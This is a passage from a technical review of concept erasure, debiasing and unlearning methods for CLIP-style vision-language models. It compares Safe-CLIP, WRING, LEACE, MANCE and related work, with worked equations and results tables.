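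That method had no effect in one team's runs, but when Zhang and colleagues tried it on the ResNet-50, it reduced accuracy on airplanes to 1.1% and ImageNet accuracy from 59.8% to 26.8%. Yang, Dai and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because its code and detailed settings weren't available. Comparisons between unlearning methods seem to depend heavily on who sets up the baselines.

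Accuracies as low as ICED's on airplanes (0% or 1.2%) also raise doubt about whether the concept has been erased. With ten classes, a model that knew nothing about airplanes would guess right about 10% of the time. To score far below that, a model must still be able to tell airplanes from other pictures well enough to avoid the right answer.

### Unsafe content

Poppi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP to change how it embeds unsafe content, such as nudity and violence, and called the resulting model Safe-CLIP. They tested it with ViSU, a dataset in which each unsafe picture and caption has a safe counterpart. They searched a collection of safe and unsafe items and counted a search as successful if the matching safe item was among the first ten results, whether the query was safe or unsafe.

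Gentile and colleagues repeated the test to compare Safe-CLIP with their method, SITH, which deletes directions inside attention heads. The table gives recall at 10, in percent.

| Model | Safe text | Safe image | Unsafe text | Unsafe image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 69.2 | 73.9 | 46.3 | 62.3 |
| OpenCLIP, unedited | 75.1 | 77.0 | 29.3 | 38.9 |
| OpenCLIP with SITH | 74.5 | 77.3 | 29.5 | 40.4 |

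For unsafe queries, SITH adds 0.2 points for text and 1.5 for images, which leaves it 17 and 22 points behind Safe-CLIP. On safe queries, the unedited OpenCLIP already beats Safe-CLIP by about as much as SITH does, so the edit does not explain the advantage that Gentile and colleagues point out.

The comparison doesn't show exactly how much training helped, because Safe-CLIP started from OpenAI's CLIP and SITH from OpenCLIP, and there is no result for OpenAI's unedited model. But the gap on unsafe queries is large enough to suggest that training has an advantage. A model scores well on this test when an unsafe query retrieves one particular safe item. Fine-tuning can move the query's embedding towards that item, whereas SITH can only remove something from the embedding, and what remains may not be closest to that item. SITH also edits only the image encoder, so an unsafe caption used as a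 query keeps its original embedding.

### Data, computing time and repeated requests

Calibrated projection takes one matrix inversion. Berg and colleagues trained two vectors in about three hours on one graphics processor. Yang, Dai and colleagues report 39 minutes per epoch for CIFAR-100 and 147 for Flickr30K on an older processor, or about 13 and 49 hours for 20 epochs. That is still a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train CLIP from scratch.

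Data can be harder to obtain than computing time, even when the collection is public. Yang, Dai and colleagues could download and clean only about 1,000 image-text pairs an hour from Conceptual 12M, so they used 120,000 pairs, or 1% of it.

A narrow retain set is risky because the model can adapt to it and lose its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of reminding steps after CIFAR-10's airplane class had been erased from CLIP, using 64 pictures from the other CIFAR-10 classes in each step. ImageNet accuracy was 44.9% after five steps, 25.8% after 30 and 0.8% after 100. Accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes peaked at 20 steps, so anyone monitoring only that accuracy would have missed a drop of several points on ImageNet.

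Each new request to forget something normally requires another round of training. Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this by merging the weights of three models that had separately forgotten ships, airplanes and cats. The merged model recognised 5.1% of ships, 5.7% of airplanes and 1.9% of cats. Accuracy on horses fell only from 84.3% to 80.1%, but accuracy on dogs fell from 67.7% to 51.5% and on deer from 59.4% to 42.8%.

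## Does removing one concept strengthen other biases?

Making CLIP forget one kind of monkey also made it much worse at recognising household objects. Edits to a frozen model do less obvious damage, but they can also have unintended effects. In MIT News' *Solving the “Whac-a-mole dilemma”* (2026), the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi gives the example of an image search for clinical staff, where removing racial bias could strengthen gender bias. Researchers call this the whac-a-mole problem, after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns of the same problem in image classifiers generally.

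Gerych and colleagues argue that the geometry of projection causes it to strengthen other biases. They propose a different edit, WRING (Weighted Rotational DebiasING), to avoid this effect.

### How projection stretches what is left

Take a search query with embedding $v$, such as "a loyal dog", and two attributes with embeddings $d_1$ and $d_2$, such as Labrador and pit bull. Gerych and colleagues define the query's bias as

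$$\text{bias}(v, d_1, d_2) = \cos(v, d_1) - \cos(v, d_2)$$

A positive value means that the query is closer to Labradors. Now suppose that we project out another concept, the background. This subtracts $Pv$, the part of the query that lies in the background subspace, and leaves a shorter vector. Cosine similarity divides by length, so if $d_1$ and $d_2$ have length one, the breed bias becomes

$$\frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert v - Pv \rVert}\,\text{bias}(v, d_1, d_2) + \frac{Pv \cdot d_2 - Pv \cdot d_1}{\lVert v - Pv \rVert}$$

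If the breed directions are perpendicular to the background subspace, the second term is zero and projection always enlarges the breed bias. For example, if a query of length 1 has a background component of length 0.6, the rest has length $\sqrt{1 - 0.36} = 0.8$. A breed bias of 0.08 then grows by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25, to 0.10.

If the concepts overlap, the removed part has its own breed bias. If it is closer to Labradors by 0.03, the overall bias falls to (0.08 − 0.03)/0.8 = 0.0625. If it is closer to pit bulls by 0.03, the overall bias rises to (0.08 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.1375. The bias stays at 0.08 only if the removed part is closer to Labradors by exactly 0.016.

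Gerych and colleagues expect the directions for different concepts to overlap little in most cases, because random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Their measurements support this on two face datasets and a dog dataset, where the highest average cosine similarity between directions was about 0.025. They support it less on fashion images, where the concepts were season, colour and gender and the highest average was 0.23.

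### Does the stretching change a search result?

Multiplying a query by a constant multiplies every image's score by that constant. The stretching widens the score gap between Labradors and pit bulls by a factor of 1.25, but it widens every other gap by the same factor, so a search still returns the images in the same order.

It can matter if a system returns every picture above a fixed cosine similarity. It can also matter if a system compares scores from different queries, as in zero-shot classification, and projection shortens one class vector more than another.

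Removing the background component does change the order. Suppose that, within each breed, the background contributes a standard deviation of 0.03 to the scores for "a loyal dog" and everything else contributes 0.04, and that Labradors score 0.02 higher on average. If the two sources are independent, the combined standard deviation is 0.05 and the gap between the breeds is 0.4 standard deviations. Without the background, the gap is 0.5 standard deviations. With normally distributed scores and equal numbers of each breed, the Labradors' share of the top 5% rises from about 70% to 74%.

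In this example, the background acted as noise that put some pit bulls in the top results. The outcome would be different if breed and background were correlated in the collection. If most of the Labradors were outdoors and the query favoured outdoor pictures, removing the background could lower their share of the top results.

For classifiers, Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives the exact condition under which removing one shortcut exposes another. The model is linear, so each feature adds to the score of the right class or subtracts from it. UrbanCars, a dataset that Li and colleagues used in 2023 to document the whac-a-mole effect, has two shortcuts, the background and an object that appears with the car. Suppose that the car itself contributes 1.0, the background 1.2 and the object 0.8. If the background is misleading but the object helps, the total is

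$$1.0 - 1.2 + 0.8 = 0.6$$

and the classifier is right. Without the object, the total is −0.2 and it is wrong. In general, removing a helpful shortcut turns a right answer into a wrong one when the total was positive but no larger than that shortcut's contribution.

If both shortcuts mislead, removing the object raises the total from −1.0 to −0.2. Worst-group accuracy over all combinations of shortcuts therefore never falls in this model, even though accuracy in some groups does. Someone who looks only at worst-group accuracy would miss the whac-a-mole effect.

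Alavi's simulations matched the predicted direction of change in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. The theory is about training on edited images, but a zero-shot class score is also a sum, so the same arithmetic should apply to an edit of CLIP that removes one shortcut cleanly. The theory also assumes that every training image is edited. When half were edited, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

### WRING: replacing what projection removes

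WRING fills the gap that projection leaves:

$$v_{\text{WRING}} = v - Pv + \lVert Pv \rVert\, w$$

Here $w$ is a vector of length one in the removed subspace that has the same cosine similarity to every attribute of the concept, such as "indoors" and "outdoors". It points along $A(A^\top A)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, where the columns of $A$ are the attribute directions, scaled to length one, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. In the numerical example, the new part has length 0.6 and is perpendicular to the rest, so the query's length stays at 1 and an orthogonal bias stays at 0.08.

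With two attributes, $w$ lies halfway between their directions. The removed subspace contains both what distinguishes the attributes and what they share. Projection deletes both parts, whereas WRING deletes the distinction and puts the whole length of 0.6 into the shared part. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025), Zhao, Li and colleagues describe a related method that removes the subspace and puts back a neutral average. They report an average improvement of 18.5% on four fairness measures.

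Gerych and colleagues first compared WRING with projection on artificial data. Each "image" was the sum of a signal and one attribute from each of two concepts, all pointing in separate directions. Projection increased the query's bias on the untouched concept and WRING didn't. But WRING adds the same amount to every image's score here, so the two methods rank the images identically. The amount is the same because $w$ is equally similar to both attributes of the removed concept and, if the signal is perpendicular to it, unrelated to everything else.

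### Tests on faces, dogs and clothes

Real photographs are a better test. In each run, Gerych and colleagues removed one of two concepts and measured the change in the other. For the faces in FairFace and CelebA, the concepts were gender and race, and the queries were words for appearance, behaviour and media portrayal, such as "elegant", "bossy" and "exotic". CelebA has no race labels, so they used CLIP to predict whether each person was Black or white. For Spawrious, which contains dogs of several breeds on several backgrounds, the queries included "guarding".

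They measured bias as the largest difference between a group's share of the top search results and its share of the whole dataset. The table averages their ViT-L/14 results over query types and removed concepts. It covers the versions of both methods that take their directions from labelled images.

| Dataset | Target bias, unedited | After projection | After WRING | Change in other bias, projection | Change in other bias, WRING |
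|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| CelebA | 0.148 | 0.065 | 0.062 | 0.080 | 0.011 |
| Spawrious | 0.282 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

Both methods remove the target bias about equally well, but WRING changes the other bias much less. The last two columns show the size of each change, whether it was an increase or a decrease. The largest change was on CelebA, where projecting out race changed the gender bias of the behaviour queries by 0.205 from a starting value of 0.177. This measure can't fall below zero, so most of the change must have been an increase. WRING changed the same bias by 0.005. Projecting out gender changed racial bias by only 0.004.

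Stretching can't explain any of this, because the measure depends only on the order of the results. A more likely cause is that projection also removes whatever the query shares with photographs of people in general. Gerych and colleagues' appendix describes the image directions being projected out as average embeddings of each group's photographs, and those averages must have a lot in common. WRING puts a shared component back. This explanation is only a guess, and the paper has no experiment that separates the two causes.

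The results with text directions fit this explanation. Gerych and colleagues build these directions by subtracting neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person" from the group prompts, which cancels much of the shared part. The next table gives the target bias and then the percentage change in the other bias, averaged over the three datasets. SFID, an earlier method, finds the coordinates most useful for telling the groups apart and overwrites them with neutral values.

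| Method | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.167 / 0 | 0.135 / 0 | 0.145 / 0 |
| Projection, text directions | 0.150 / −0.6 | 0.161 / −0.3 | 0.162 / +0.6 |
| Projection, image directions | 0.048 / +26.7 | 0.047 / +20.8 | 0.040 / +5.3 |
| SFID | 0.146 / +4.8 | 0.152 / +1.4 | 0.131 / −0.4 |
| WRING, text directions | 0.152 / −0.8 | 0.158 / +1.0 | 0.153 / +0.3 |
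| WRING, image directions | 0.048 / +0.4 | 0.045 / −1.5 | 0.044 / +1.6 |

Projection with text directions hardly changed the other bias, but it also did little to reduce the target bias, which grew in two of the three models. The case against projection therefore depends on the version that uses labelled images. Even that version's effect is unpredictable, since the changes of 26.7%, 20.8% and 5.3% have standard deviations of 16 to 21 percentage points.

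Gerych and colleagues suggest replacing projection with WRING in other methods. They tried this on FairFace in a method that computes separate directions for each query, and again the other bias changed less.

In classification, the two methods are harder to tell apart. Removing gender raised worst-group accuracy for hair colour on CelebA from 72.8% to 78.9% with projection and to 80.6% with WRING. These percentages match 131, 142 and 145 of the 180 blond men in the test set, so WRING's advantage may be three photographs. When the groups were defined by age, skin tone or nose shape, projection lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.1 to 2.3 points and WRING by 0.7 to 1.8. WRING did more harm for skin tone, where the gap between average and worst-group accuracy grew from 5.3 points in the unedited model to 6.4 after projection and 8.9 after WRING.

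On the fashion images, Gerych and colleagues measured how accurately CLIP retrieved tops and bottoms after each edit. Their results for text directions don't support their conclusion that WRING consistently maintains accuracy. With ViT-B/32, removing season lowered accuracy on tops from 43.8% to 14.1% and raised it on bottoms from 25.7% to 46.0%. Accuracy changed less with image directions, although removing colour from the LAION-2B model lowered it on tops from 81.3% to 63.2%.

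### A closed-form compromise

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, also want to keep what the attributes share. They object that prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" both name the profession, so projecting out both prompts removes it along with gender. This objection applies less to Chuang and colleagues, whose gender prompts for CelebA don't name a class.

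Lian and colleagues remove only the differences between group vectors. To get one vector per group, they have a language model write several versions of each prompt, such as "a photo of a man doctor" and "a photo of a masculine doctor", and average the embeddings. The differences between these vectors span the attribute subspace, which is a single direction when there are two genders.

The method then splits an embedding $e$ of length one into a part $e_\parallel$ inside the subspace and a part $e_\perp$ outside it. The edited embedding is

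$$u = \alpha\,\frac{e_\parallel}{\lVert e_\parallel \rVert} + \sqrt{1 - \alpha^2}\,\frac{e_\perp}{\lVert e_\perp \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ is how much of the attribute stays. Setting $\alpha = \lVert e_\parallel \rVert$ leaves the embedding unchanged, and $\alpha = 0$ is projection followed by rescaling. The cost of the edit, which Lian and colleagues call utility loss, is $1 - u \cdot e$.

Less attribute always means more utility loss. To choose a compromise, Lian and colleagues express each as a fraction of its largest value and pick the $\alpha$ that makes the two fractions equal. This has an exact solution:

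$$\alpha^* = \frac{E - \lVert e_\perp \rVert \sqrt{E^2 - \lVert e_\parallel \rVert^2}}{E^2 + \lVert e_\perp \rVert^2}, \qquad E = \lVert e_\parallel \rVert + \frac{1 - \lVert e_\perp \rVert}{\lVert e_\parallel \rVert}$$

With a component of 0.6 as before, $E$ is 0.933 and $\alpha^*$ is about 0.24. The edit keeps 40% of the attribute component, and the utility loss is 0.08, compared with 0.20 for full projection. The rest of the vector still grows from 0.8 to 0.97, so an orthogonal bias of 0.08 becomes 0.097, almost as large as with full projection.

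The distinctive part of Lian and colleagues' solution is its rule for choosing $\alpha$, which needs no data. They describe the solution as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other vector contains less of the attribute at the same utility loss, but their analysis shows that full projection and every compromise in between are also Pareto-optimal.

They also prove a limit on how much the cosine similarity between an image and a sentence can change when the method edits both:

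$$\left| u_I \cdot u_T - e_I \cdot e_T \right| \le \sqrt{2\ell_I} + \sqrt{2\ell_T}$$

where $\ell_I$ and $\ell_T$ are the utility losses of the image and text embeddings. If both are 0.08, the limit is 0.80. Even if the attribute component is only 0.1 in each embedding, the limit is 0.12, and a difference of 0.05 is already enough to change CLIP's answer decisively. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee concerns geometry and not accuracy.

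Lian and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the bound. The table gives results for ViT-L/14. On CelebA, the task is to classify hair colour, and the groups combine gender and age. The accuracy gap is the average difference in accuracy between pairs of groups, for the hair colour where that difference is larger. On Flickr30K, the skew compares each gender's share of the top 1,000 results with its share of the collection. A dash means they didn't test the method on that task.

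| Method | CelebA F1 | CelebA accuracy gap | Flickr30K recall at 5 | Flickr30K gender skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 54.0 | 45.0 | 91.0 | 0.203 |
| Projection | 49.3 | 42.1 | 84.4 | 0.141 |
| Calibrated projection | 50.1 | 42.4 | 85.3 | 0.143 |
| RoboShot | 52.3 | 40.0 | – | – |
| FairerCLIP (trained with labels) | 53.1 | 41.4 | 87.9 | 0.122 |
| Closed form | 56.5 | 40.1 | 90.4 | 0.118 |

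The closed-form method keeps nearly all of the recall that projection loses and reduces the skew further, and on CelebA it improves the F1 score. However, a gap of 40 points between groups is still very large. On FACET, a set of photographs of people in 18 occupations, the corresponding gender gap fell only from 49.8 to 47.5 points. These tests also measure only the attributes that the method edited, so they can't show whether it strengthens a bias that nobody considered.

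### Is it necessary to edit both images and text?

Lian and colleagues found that editing both images and text reduced bias more than editing either alone. On Flickr30K, the gender skew fell from 0.203 to 0.134 when they edited only the images, 0.133 when they edited only the text, and 0.118 when they edited both. The CelebA gap fell from 45.0 points to 41.7, 41.1 and 40.1, respectively. Either edit alone achieved at least two thirds of the improvement from editing both.

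A second edit probably helps because the first one is incomplete. Suppose an image and a sentence both have a component of 0.6 along the gender direction, which adds 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to their cosine similarity. If an edit reduces a component to 0.24, editing one of them reduces this contribution to 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.14, and editing both reduces it to 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.06. Fully projecting the direction out of either one alone would reduce it to zero.

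### When the user asks for the attribute

Full projection has a bigger downside in image generation, where a prompt may ask for the attribute it removes. Lian and colleagues edited the text embeddings for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and generated pictures for 34 occupations. Human annotators found that, for the five most unbalanced occupations, projection and the closed-form method reduced the gender imbalance about equally, from a split of roughly 91–9 to 70–30.

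They then tested prompts that specified a gender, such as "a photo of a male dentist". On the five prompts whose pictures matched the text least well, the unedited generator drew the requested gender 75.4% of the time. This fell to 53.4% with projection and 56.6% with calibrated projection, but only to 74.6% with the closed-form method. Averaged over all 34 gendered prompts, an automatic score for how well the pictures matched the text fell with every method, from 32.8 to 19.7 with projection and to 24.2 with the closed-form method.

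## Can the erased concept still be recovered?

Recovering an erased concept sometimes takes no effort, because editing the class prompts to erase a concept such as the background leaves it in every image embedding. Editing the image embeddings removes more, but only along the targeted directions.

Suppose changing land to water in an image shifts its embedding by a vector $\delta$ on average. If we project out a text direction whose cosine similarity with $\delta$ is 0.5, the remaining part of $\delta$ has $\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2}$, or about 87%, of the original length. Even with a cosine similarity of 0.9, about 44% remains. A linear probe trained on the edited embeddings can use this remainder to distinguish land from water, provided the embeddings don't vary too much along it for other reasons.

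*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) was an early warning that an erased concept can still be recovered. It examined word embeddings from which other researchers, including Bolukbasi and colleagues, had removed the gender direction. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to other stereotypically female words such as "receptionist". Words with the same original bias still clustered together, and a classifier could usually predict a word's original bias from its edited embedding.

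Their test trains a new classifier after the edit, which SpLiCE's glasses experiment didn't do.

### LEACE: making the averages equal

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, start from labelled examples instead of a description. Let $\mu$ be the average of all the embeddings, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, and $\delta$ the average embedding with water minus the average with land. For a concept with two values, the edit is

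$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{(x - \mu)\cdot \Sigma^{-1}\delta}{\delta \cdot \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\ \delta$$

The fraction measures how far a picture leans towards water, and the edit moves the picture's embedding back along $\delta$ by that amount. The average fraction is exactly 1 higher for pictures with water than for pictures with land, so the edit subtracts the whole of $\delta$ from the difference between the two groups' average embeddings.

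The formula comes from requiring zero covariance between the embedding and the label. If a share $p$ of the pictures have water, this covariance is $p(1-p)\,\delta$, so it is zero only when the two averages are equal. Ordinary projection along $\delta$ would also make them equal, but LEACE does so with the smallest average squared change to the embeddings of any linear edit plus a constant shift.

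A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of coordinates, so when the average of each coordinate is the same for water as for land, the average score is too, whatever the weights. The loss functions that people normally use for training, such as that of logistic regression, are convex, so spreading scores out around their average never lowers the average loss. No linear classifier can therefore have a lower average loss than the best one that gives every picture the same score.

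LEACE needs labelled images because $\delta$ and $\Sigma$ describe how image embeddings vary. A text method replaces $\delta$ with a guess based on sentences, so it doesn't need labelled images, but it loses LEACE's guarantee.

The labels can also mislead. In the Waterbirds training set, the difference between the averages for water and land contains 84% of the difference between a waterbird and a landbird. Set $y = 1$ for waterbirds and $a = 1$ for water, and 0 otherwise. If bird and background simply add up in the embedding, the only combination of the two that a linear classifier can still read after LEACE is

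$$y - 0.84\,a$$

Water would then count against "waterbird", which is the original problem in reverse. Weighting all four groups equally when computing the averages would avoid this.

### When a nonlinear classifier still finds the concept

Suppose one coordinate of the embedding records brightness. Half of the pictures with water show a sunlit sea and have the value 1, and the other half show a lake at dusk and have the value −1. All the pictures with land have the value 0. The average is 0 for both backgrounds, so LEACE leaves the coordinate unchanged. If the two backgrounds are equally common, logistic regression on this coordinate gives every picture a 50% chance of showing water. But a classifier that squares the coordinate and answers "water" when the result is above 0.5 is right every time.

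The example also shows a limit to the linear guarantee, which covers training loss but not accuracy. The linear rule "water if the coordinate is above 0.5" correctly classifies all the land pictures and half of the water pictures, for an accuracy of 75%, though ordinary training wouldn't produce this rule.

Here the backgrounds differ in their variance. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) handles this case by projecting out the two directions in which the variances of the two classes differ most. In the example, that would delete brightness altogether, including for users who wanted it. More complicated patterns can survive this projection. If three coordinates are each 1 or −1, and their product is positive for water and negative for land, the two backgrounds can have identical averages, variances and covariances.

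### Comparing erasure methods by their effect on predictions

Researchers also use concept erasure to explain predictions. If a model stops recognising a deer once "forest" is erased, it was relying on the forest. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of erasing a concept: LEACE, SpLiCE-style deletion, and orthogonal erasure, which the paper introduces.

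Orthogonal erasure makes the smallest change to an embedding $z$ that sets its dot product with each erased concept to zero and preserves its dot product with every other concept in the vocabulary. With the concept vectors as the columns of $C$ and the desired dot products in $t$, the result is

$$r = z - C\,(C^\top C)^{+}\,(C^\top z - t)$$

where $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which also works when some concepts are combinations of others.

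Preserving the other concepts helps isolate the effect of one word, but it also preserves traces of what that word describes. In the earlier picture of a duck among bamboo, "bamboo" and "forest" each had a dot product of 0.68 with the image and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each other. Projecting out "bamboo" in the ordinary way would lower the image's dot product with "forest" to 0.27. Orthogonal erasure subtracts 1.06 times "bamboo" from the image embedding and adds 0.64 times "forest", which lowers the dot product with "bamboo" to zero but keeps the one with "forest" at 0.68.

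The comparison covered zero-shot CLIP and four other image classifiers, on images of animals and objects and on satellite photographs. For the other four, Canizales and colleagues learned a linear map into CLIP's space, erased concepts there and mapped the result back. They used vocabularies of 150 to 300 words and looked for two kinds of explanation. One is a smallest set of words that preserves the prediction when all the other words are erased, and the other is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction.

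For pictures of deer that CLIP classified correctly, "hunting" was the top explanation of both kinds. Keeping only "hunting" with orthogonal erasure preserved CLIP's answer for 74% of the pictures, and erasing only "hunting" with LEACE changed it for 58%. Some explanations made little sense, such as "fairy" and "coal" for farmland.

No erasure method was consistently best. In each of the four cases that Canizales and colleagues discuss in most detail, at least one method could account for all the pictures with five explanations or fewer, but which method did so varied. The practical differences were clearer:

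- SpLiCE-style deletion didn't work with the two VGG19 classifiers, because rewriting an embedding as a list of words often changed the prediction before anyone had deleted a word.
- LEACE needs a new calculation for every set of concepts. With one search algorithm it often ran past a limit of ten hours, while the other two methods took five to ten minutes for 700 pictures.
- A language model judged which words were relevant to each class. SpLiCE-style deletion tended to give the highest share of explanations made up entirely of sensible words.

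All of these measures depend on whether a prediction changes, so they don't rank the methods by how much of a concept remains. A small check in the appendix comes closer to measuring this. Canizales and colleagues trained linear regressors on labelled pictures to score how strongly a concept is present. In pictures with wheels, the score for "wheels" was 0.92 before any edit and 0.79 after they erased "wheels" in CLIP's space. Erasing "ears" lowered it to 0.84, so most of the fall had little to do with wheels. They don't say which erasure method they used or how much of the fall came from mapping the embeddings back and forth, but the direction for wheels learned from the labelled pictures evidently differs from the one taken from text.

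### Erasing against nonlinear probes: Obliviator and MANCE

The patterns a nonlinear eraser must remove can't be specified in advance, so it usually works in rounds. Obliviator, which Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti introduced in 2025, trains an encoder to reduce the statistical dependence between the embedding and the concept while keeping information that a chosen task needs. It then maps the result into a space of nonlinear features, projects out the directions that best predict the concept, and repeats.

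Avitan and colleagues point out that the edited vectors may have a different number of dimensions from the originals. This doesn't matter for a trained probe, but it could be a serious drawback for CLIP, because an image vector can't be compared with a sentence's vector unless both have the same number of dimensions.

MANCE keeps the dimensions and moves each embedding in small steps. It trains a small neural network to detect the concept and computes the gradient of the network's output, which gives the direction in which a change to the embedding most affects the prediction. Following the gradient directly could turn the embedding into something unlike that of any real picture. MANCE therefore finds the nearest neighbours among the unedited embeddings and computes the main directions $v_\ell$ in which they vary, with singular values $\sigma_\ell$. If $u$ is the gradient scaled to length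 one, the edit direction is

$$d = \sum_{\ell} \sigma_\ell\,(u \cdot v_\ell)\,v_\ell$$

scaled to length one as well. This keeps only the part of the gradient that matches how nearby pictures differ, and favours the directions in which they differ most. The update is then

$$x \leftarrow x - \lambda\,(x \cdot d)\,d$$

where $\lambda$ is chosen for each picture so that it moves by at most 10% of its average distance to its neighbours. There are 60 rounds, with a new network every eight, because removing the easiest clue may leave others that the old network ignored. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and the variance step.

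Avitan and colleagues tested these methods on CLIP's ViT-B/32 backbone by erasing each of the 40 CelebA attributes in turn. They trained a new nonlinear probe on the edited vectors and measured how far its accuracy exceeded that of always giving the more common answer. To measure what else was lost, they also trained probes for the five attributes least correlated with the target and the five most correlated with it. When the target is "male", the most correlated attributes include lipstick and heavy makeup.

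The table shows results when these other probes could lose at most three percentage points of accuracy on average. Each cell gives the probe's remaining advantage in points, then the number of attributes erased to within half a point of the baseline, out of those for which the method stayed within that limit. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier and projects out the direction it uses.

| Method | Least related attributes kept | Most related attributes kept |
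|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 6.4 (16 of 40) | 6.2 (16 of 37) |
| LEACE and variance step | 5.1 (22 of 40) | 4.0 (21 of 34) |
| INLP | 5.5 (26 of 40) | 5.6 (26 of 40) |
| Obliviator | 0.0 (29 of 29) | 0.0 (15 of 15) |
| MANCE | 1.3 (35 of 40) | 2.9 (30 of 40) |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 (39 of 40) | 2.6 (28 of 34) |

After LEACE, a nonlinear probe still has an average advantage of about six points, and much more for some attributes, such as 15.3 points for "attractive". Obliviator removes the advantage wherever it stays within the limit, but with the most related attributes it stays within the limit for only 15 of 40 targets. If the other probes may lose up to ten points, Obliviator erases 34 targets and MANCE++ erases 36. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how much else they damage.

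These averages probably make erasure look more complete than it is. Many CelebA attributes are rare, so a probe that always answers "no" is hard to beat even when the embedding contains the attribute. For example, LEACE appears to erase "bald" perfectly, but few people in the dataset are bald. The test set has only 300 pictures, so a single picture changes a score by a third of a percentage point. For the methods that work in rounds, Avitan and colleagues picked the round with the least leakage on the same test pictures they used for the reported results, which favours those methods over LEACE.

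Avitan and colleagues attribute the gains to keeping each step close to real embeddings. Without that constraint, the remaining advantage with the most related attributes was 7.4 points instead of 2.6, and the method stayed within the limit for only 20 targets. But this version also used one fixed value of $\lambda$ for every picture instead of individual limits, so the comparison can't separate the effects of direction and step size.

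A MANCE++ score near zero means that one kind of probe failed to find the concept. The network that guides the edit and the probe that checks it are small neural networks of the same type, so another kind of classifier might detect something they both miss. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable. In principle, moving embeddings destroys information only if different embeddings end up in the same place.

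None of the tests of MANCE used text prompts, so its effect on CLIP as a zero-shot classifier is also unclear. The edited vectors had 768 dimensions, while ViT-B/32 compares images with text in 512, so the edit was apparently applied before the final matrix that maps images into the shared space. That matrix can't restore what the edit removed, but nobody has measured how well the resulting embeddings still match sentences.

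MANCE is also slower than LEACE. On a language-model task, it took about eight minutes on a fast graphics processor, while LEACE took under four seconds. Editing a new picture with MANCE also requires searching the stored embeddings for the picture's neighbours.

### Relearning a forgotten class

Retraining a model to forget a class may change its features very little. Unlearning can reduce accuracy on that class to zero by moving the boundaries between classes, while leaving pictures of the forgotten class grouped together. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tested how easily an attacker who has the model but no pictures can recover such a class.

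One recovery method feeds random vectors into the classifier's final layer. Vectors that the classifier confidently assigns to a retained class are labelled with that class. The vectors it is least sure about, which probably lie near a boundary between classes, are labelled with the forgotten class. Retraining only the final layer on both sets pulls the forgotten class's weights towards the average of the uncertain vectors. If that average has a sufficiently positive dot product with the average embedding of real pictures of the forgotten class, those pictures' scores for the class start to rise.

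Several leading unlearning methods were easy to reverse in this way. Good general features can be enough to recognize a class that the model has never seen, so this alone doesn't prove that the methods left traces of the class. Dehghani and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on models trained from scratch without the class. Some of the unlearned models recovered the class better than the models trained without it, which is stronger evidence that they had kept information specific to it.

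They tested ordinary image classifiers on three datasets of small pictures, not CLIP. Their results are still a reason to doubt the near-zero accuracies of CLIP unlearning methods, since CLIPErase and similar methods mainly train the model to stop matching pictures of a class with its name. Someone with a few labelled pictures of apples could use the average of the pictures' embeddings as the class vector instead of the name. Checking for specific traces would be harder in CLIP, because the proper comparison is a CLIP trained from scratch without apples.

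### Which aim each test bears on

Changes in predictions, which Canizales and colleagues measure, are evidence only about suppression, as worst-group accuracy is.

The only way to test whether the representation still contains the concept is to train new classifiers after the edit, and these should include nonlinear ones. If any of them succeeds, the concept can still be recovered, whether the classifier relies on leftover traces or on good general features.

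Relearning matters for the remaining aim, that the model can no longer recognise the concept. If the model fails on the original prompt, it has lost the link between the pictures and that phrase. Researchers can test whether it has lost more than that by trying other prompts, giving it a few example pictures and retraining it briefly. For this aim, it does matter whether the model relearns the concept from leftover traces or from general features, because even a model that had never seen an apple could learn to recognise one.

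## How far do the reported gains depend on the prompts, the model and the benchmark?

Few papers on CLIP have used probes or relearning tests so far. Most report how much an edit raised worst-group accuracy over unedited CLIP, but the figure for unedited CLIP varies from paper to paper. For ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues report 45.3%, *BiPrompt* (Gupta, Das and Sethi, 2026) reports 32.9%, and *SAGE* reports 27.6%. The table shows worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent, for unedited models on Waterbirds.

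| Paper | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | 39.6 / 77.3 | – | 45.3 / 84.4 |
| Wu and Cai | – | 41.5 / 69.1 | 45.3 / 84.4 |
| Gupta and colleagues | – | 40.0 / 67.7 | 32.9 / 83.7 |
| *SAGE* | 41.0 / 88.7 | 27.5 / 80.4 | 27.6 / 88.6 |
| Yang, Nushi and colleagues | 44.9 / 90.8 | – | 34.0 / 88.5 (336 pixels) |
| Gentile and colleagues | – | – | 47.9 / 73.5 (OpenCLIP) |

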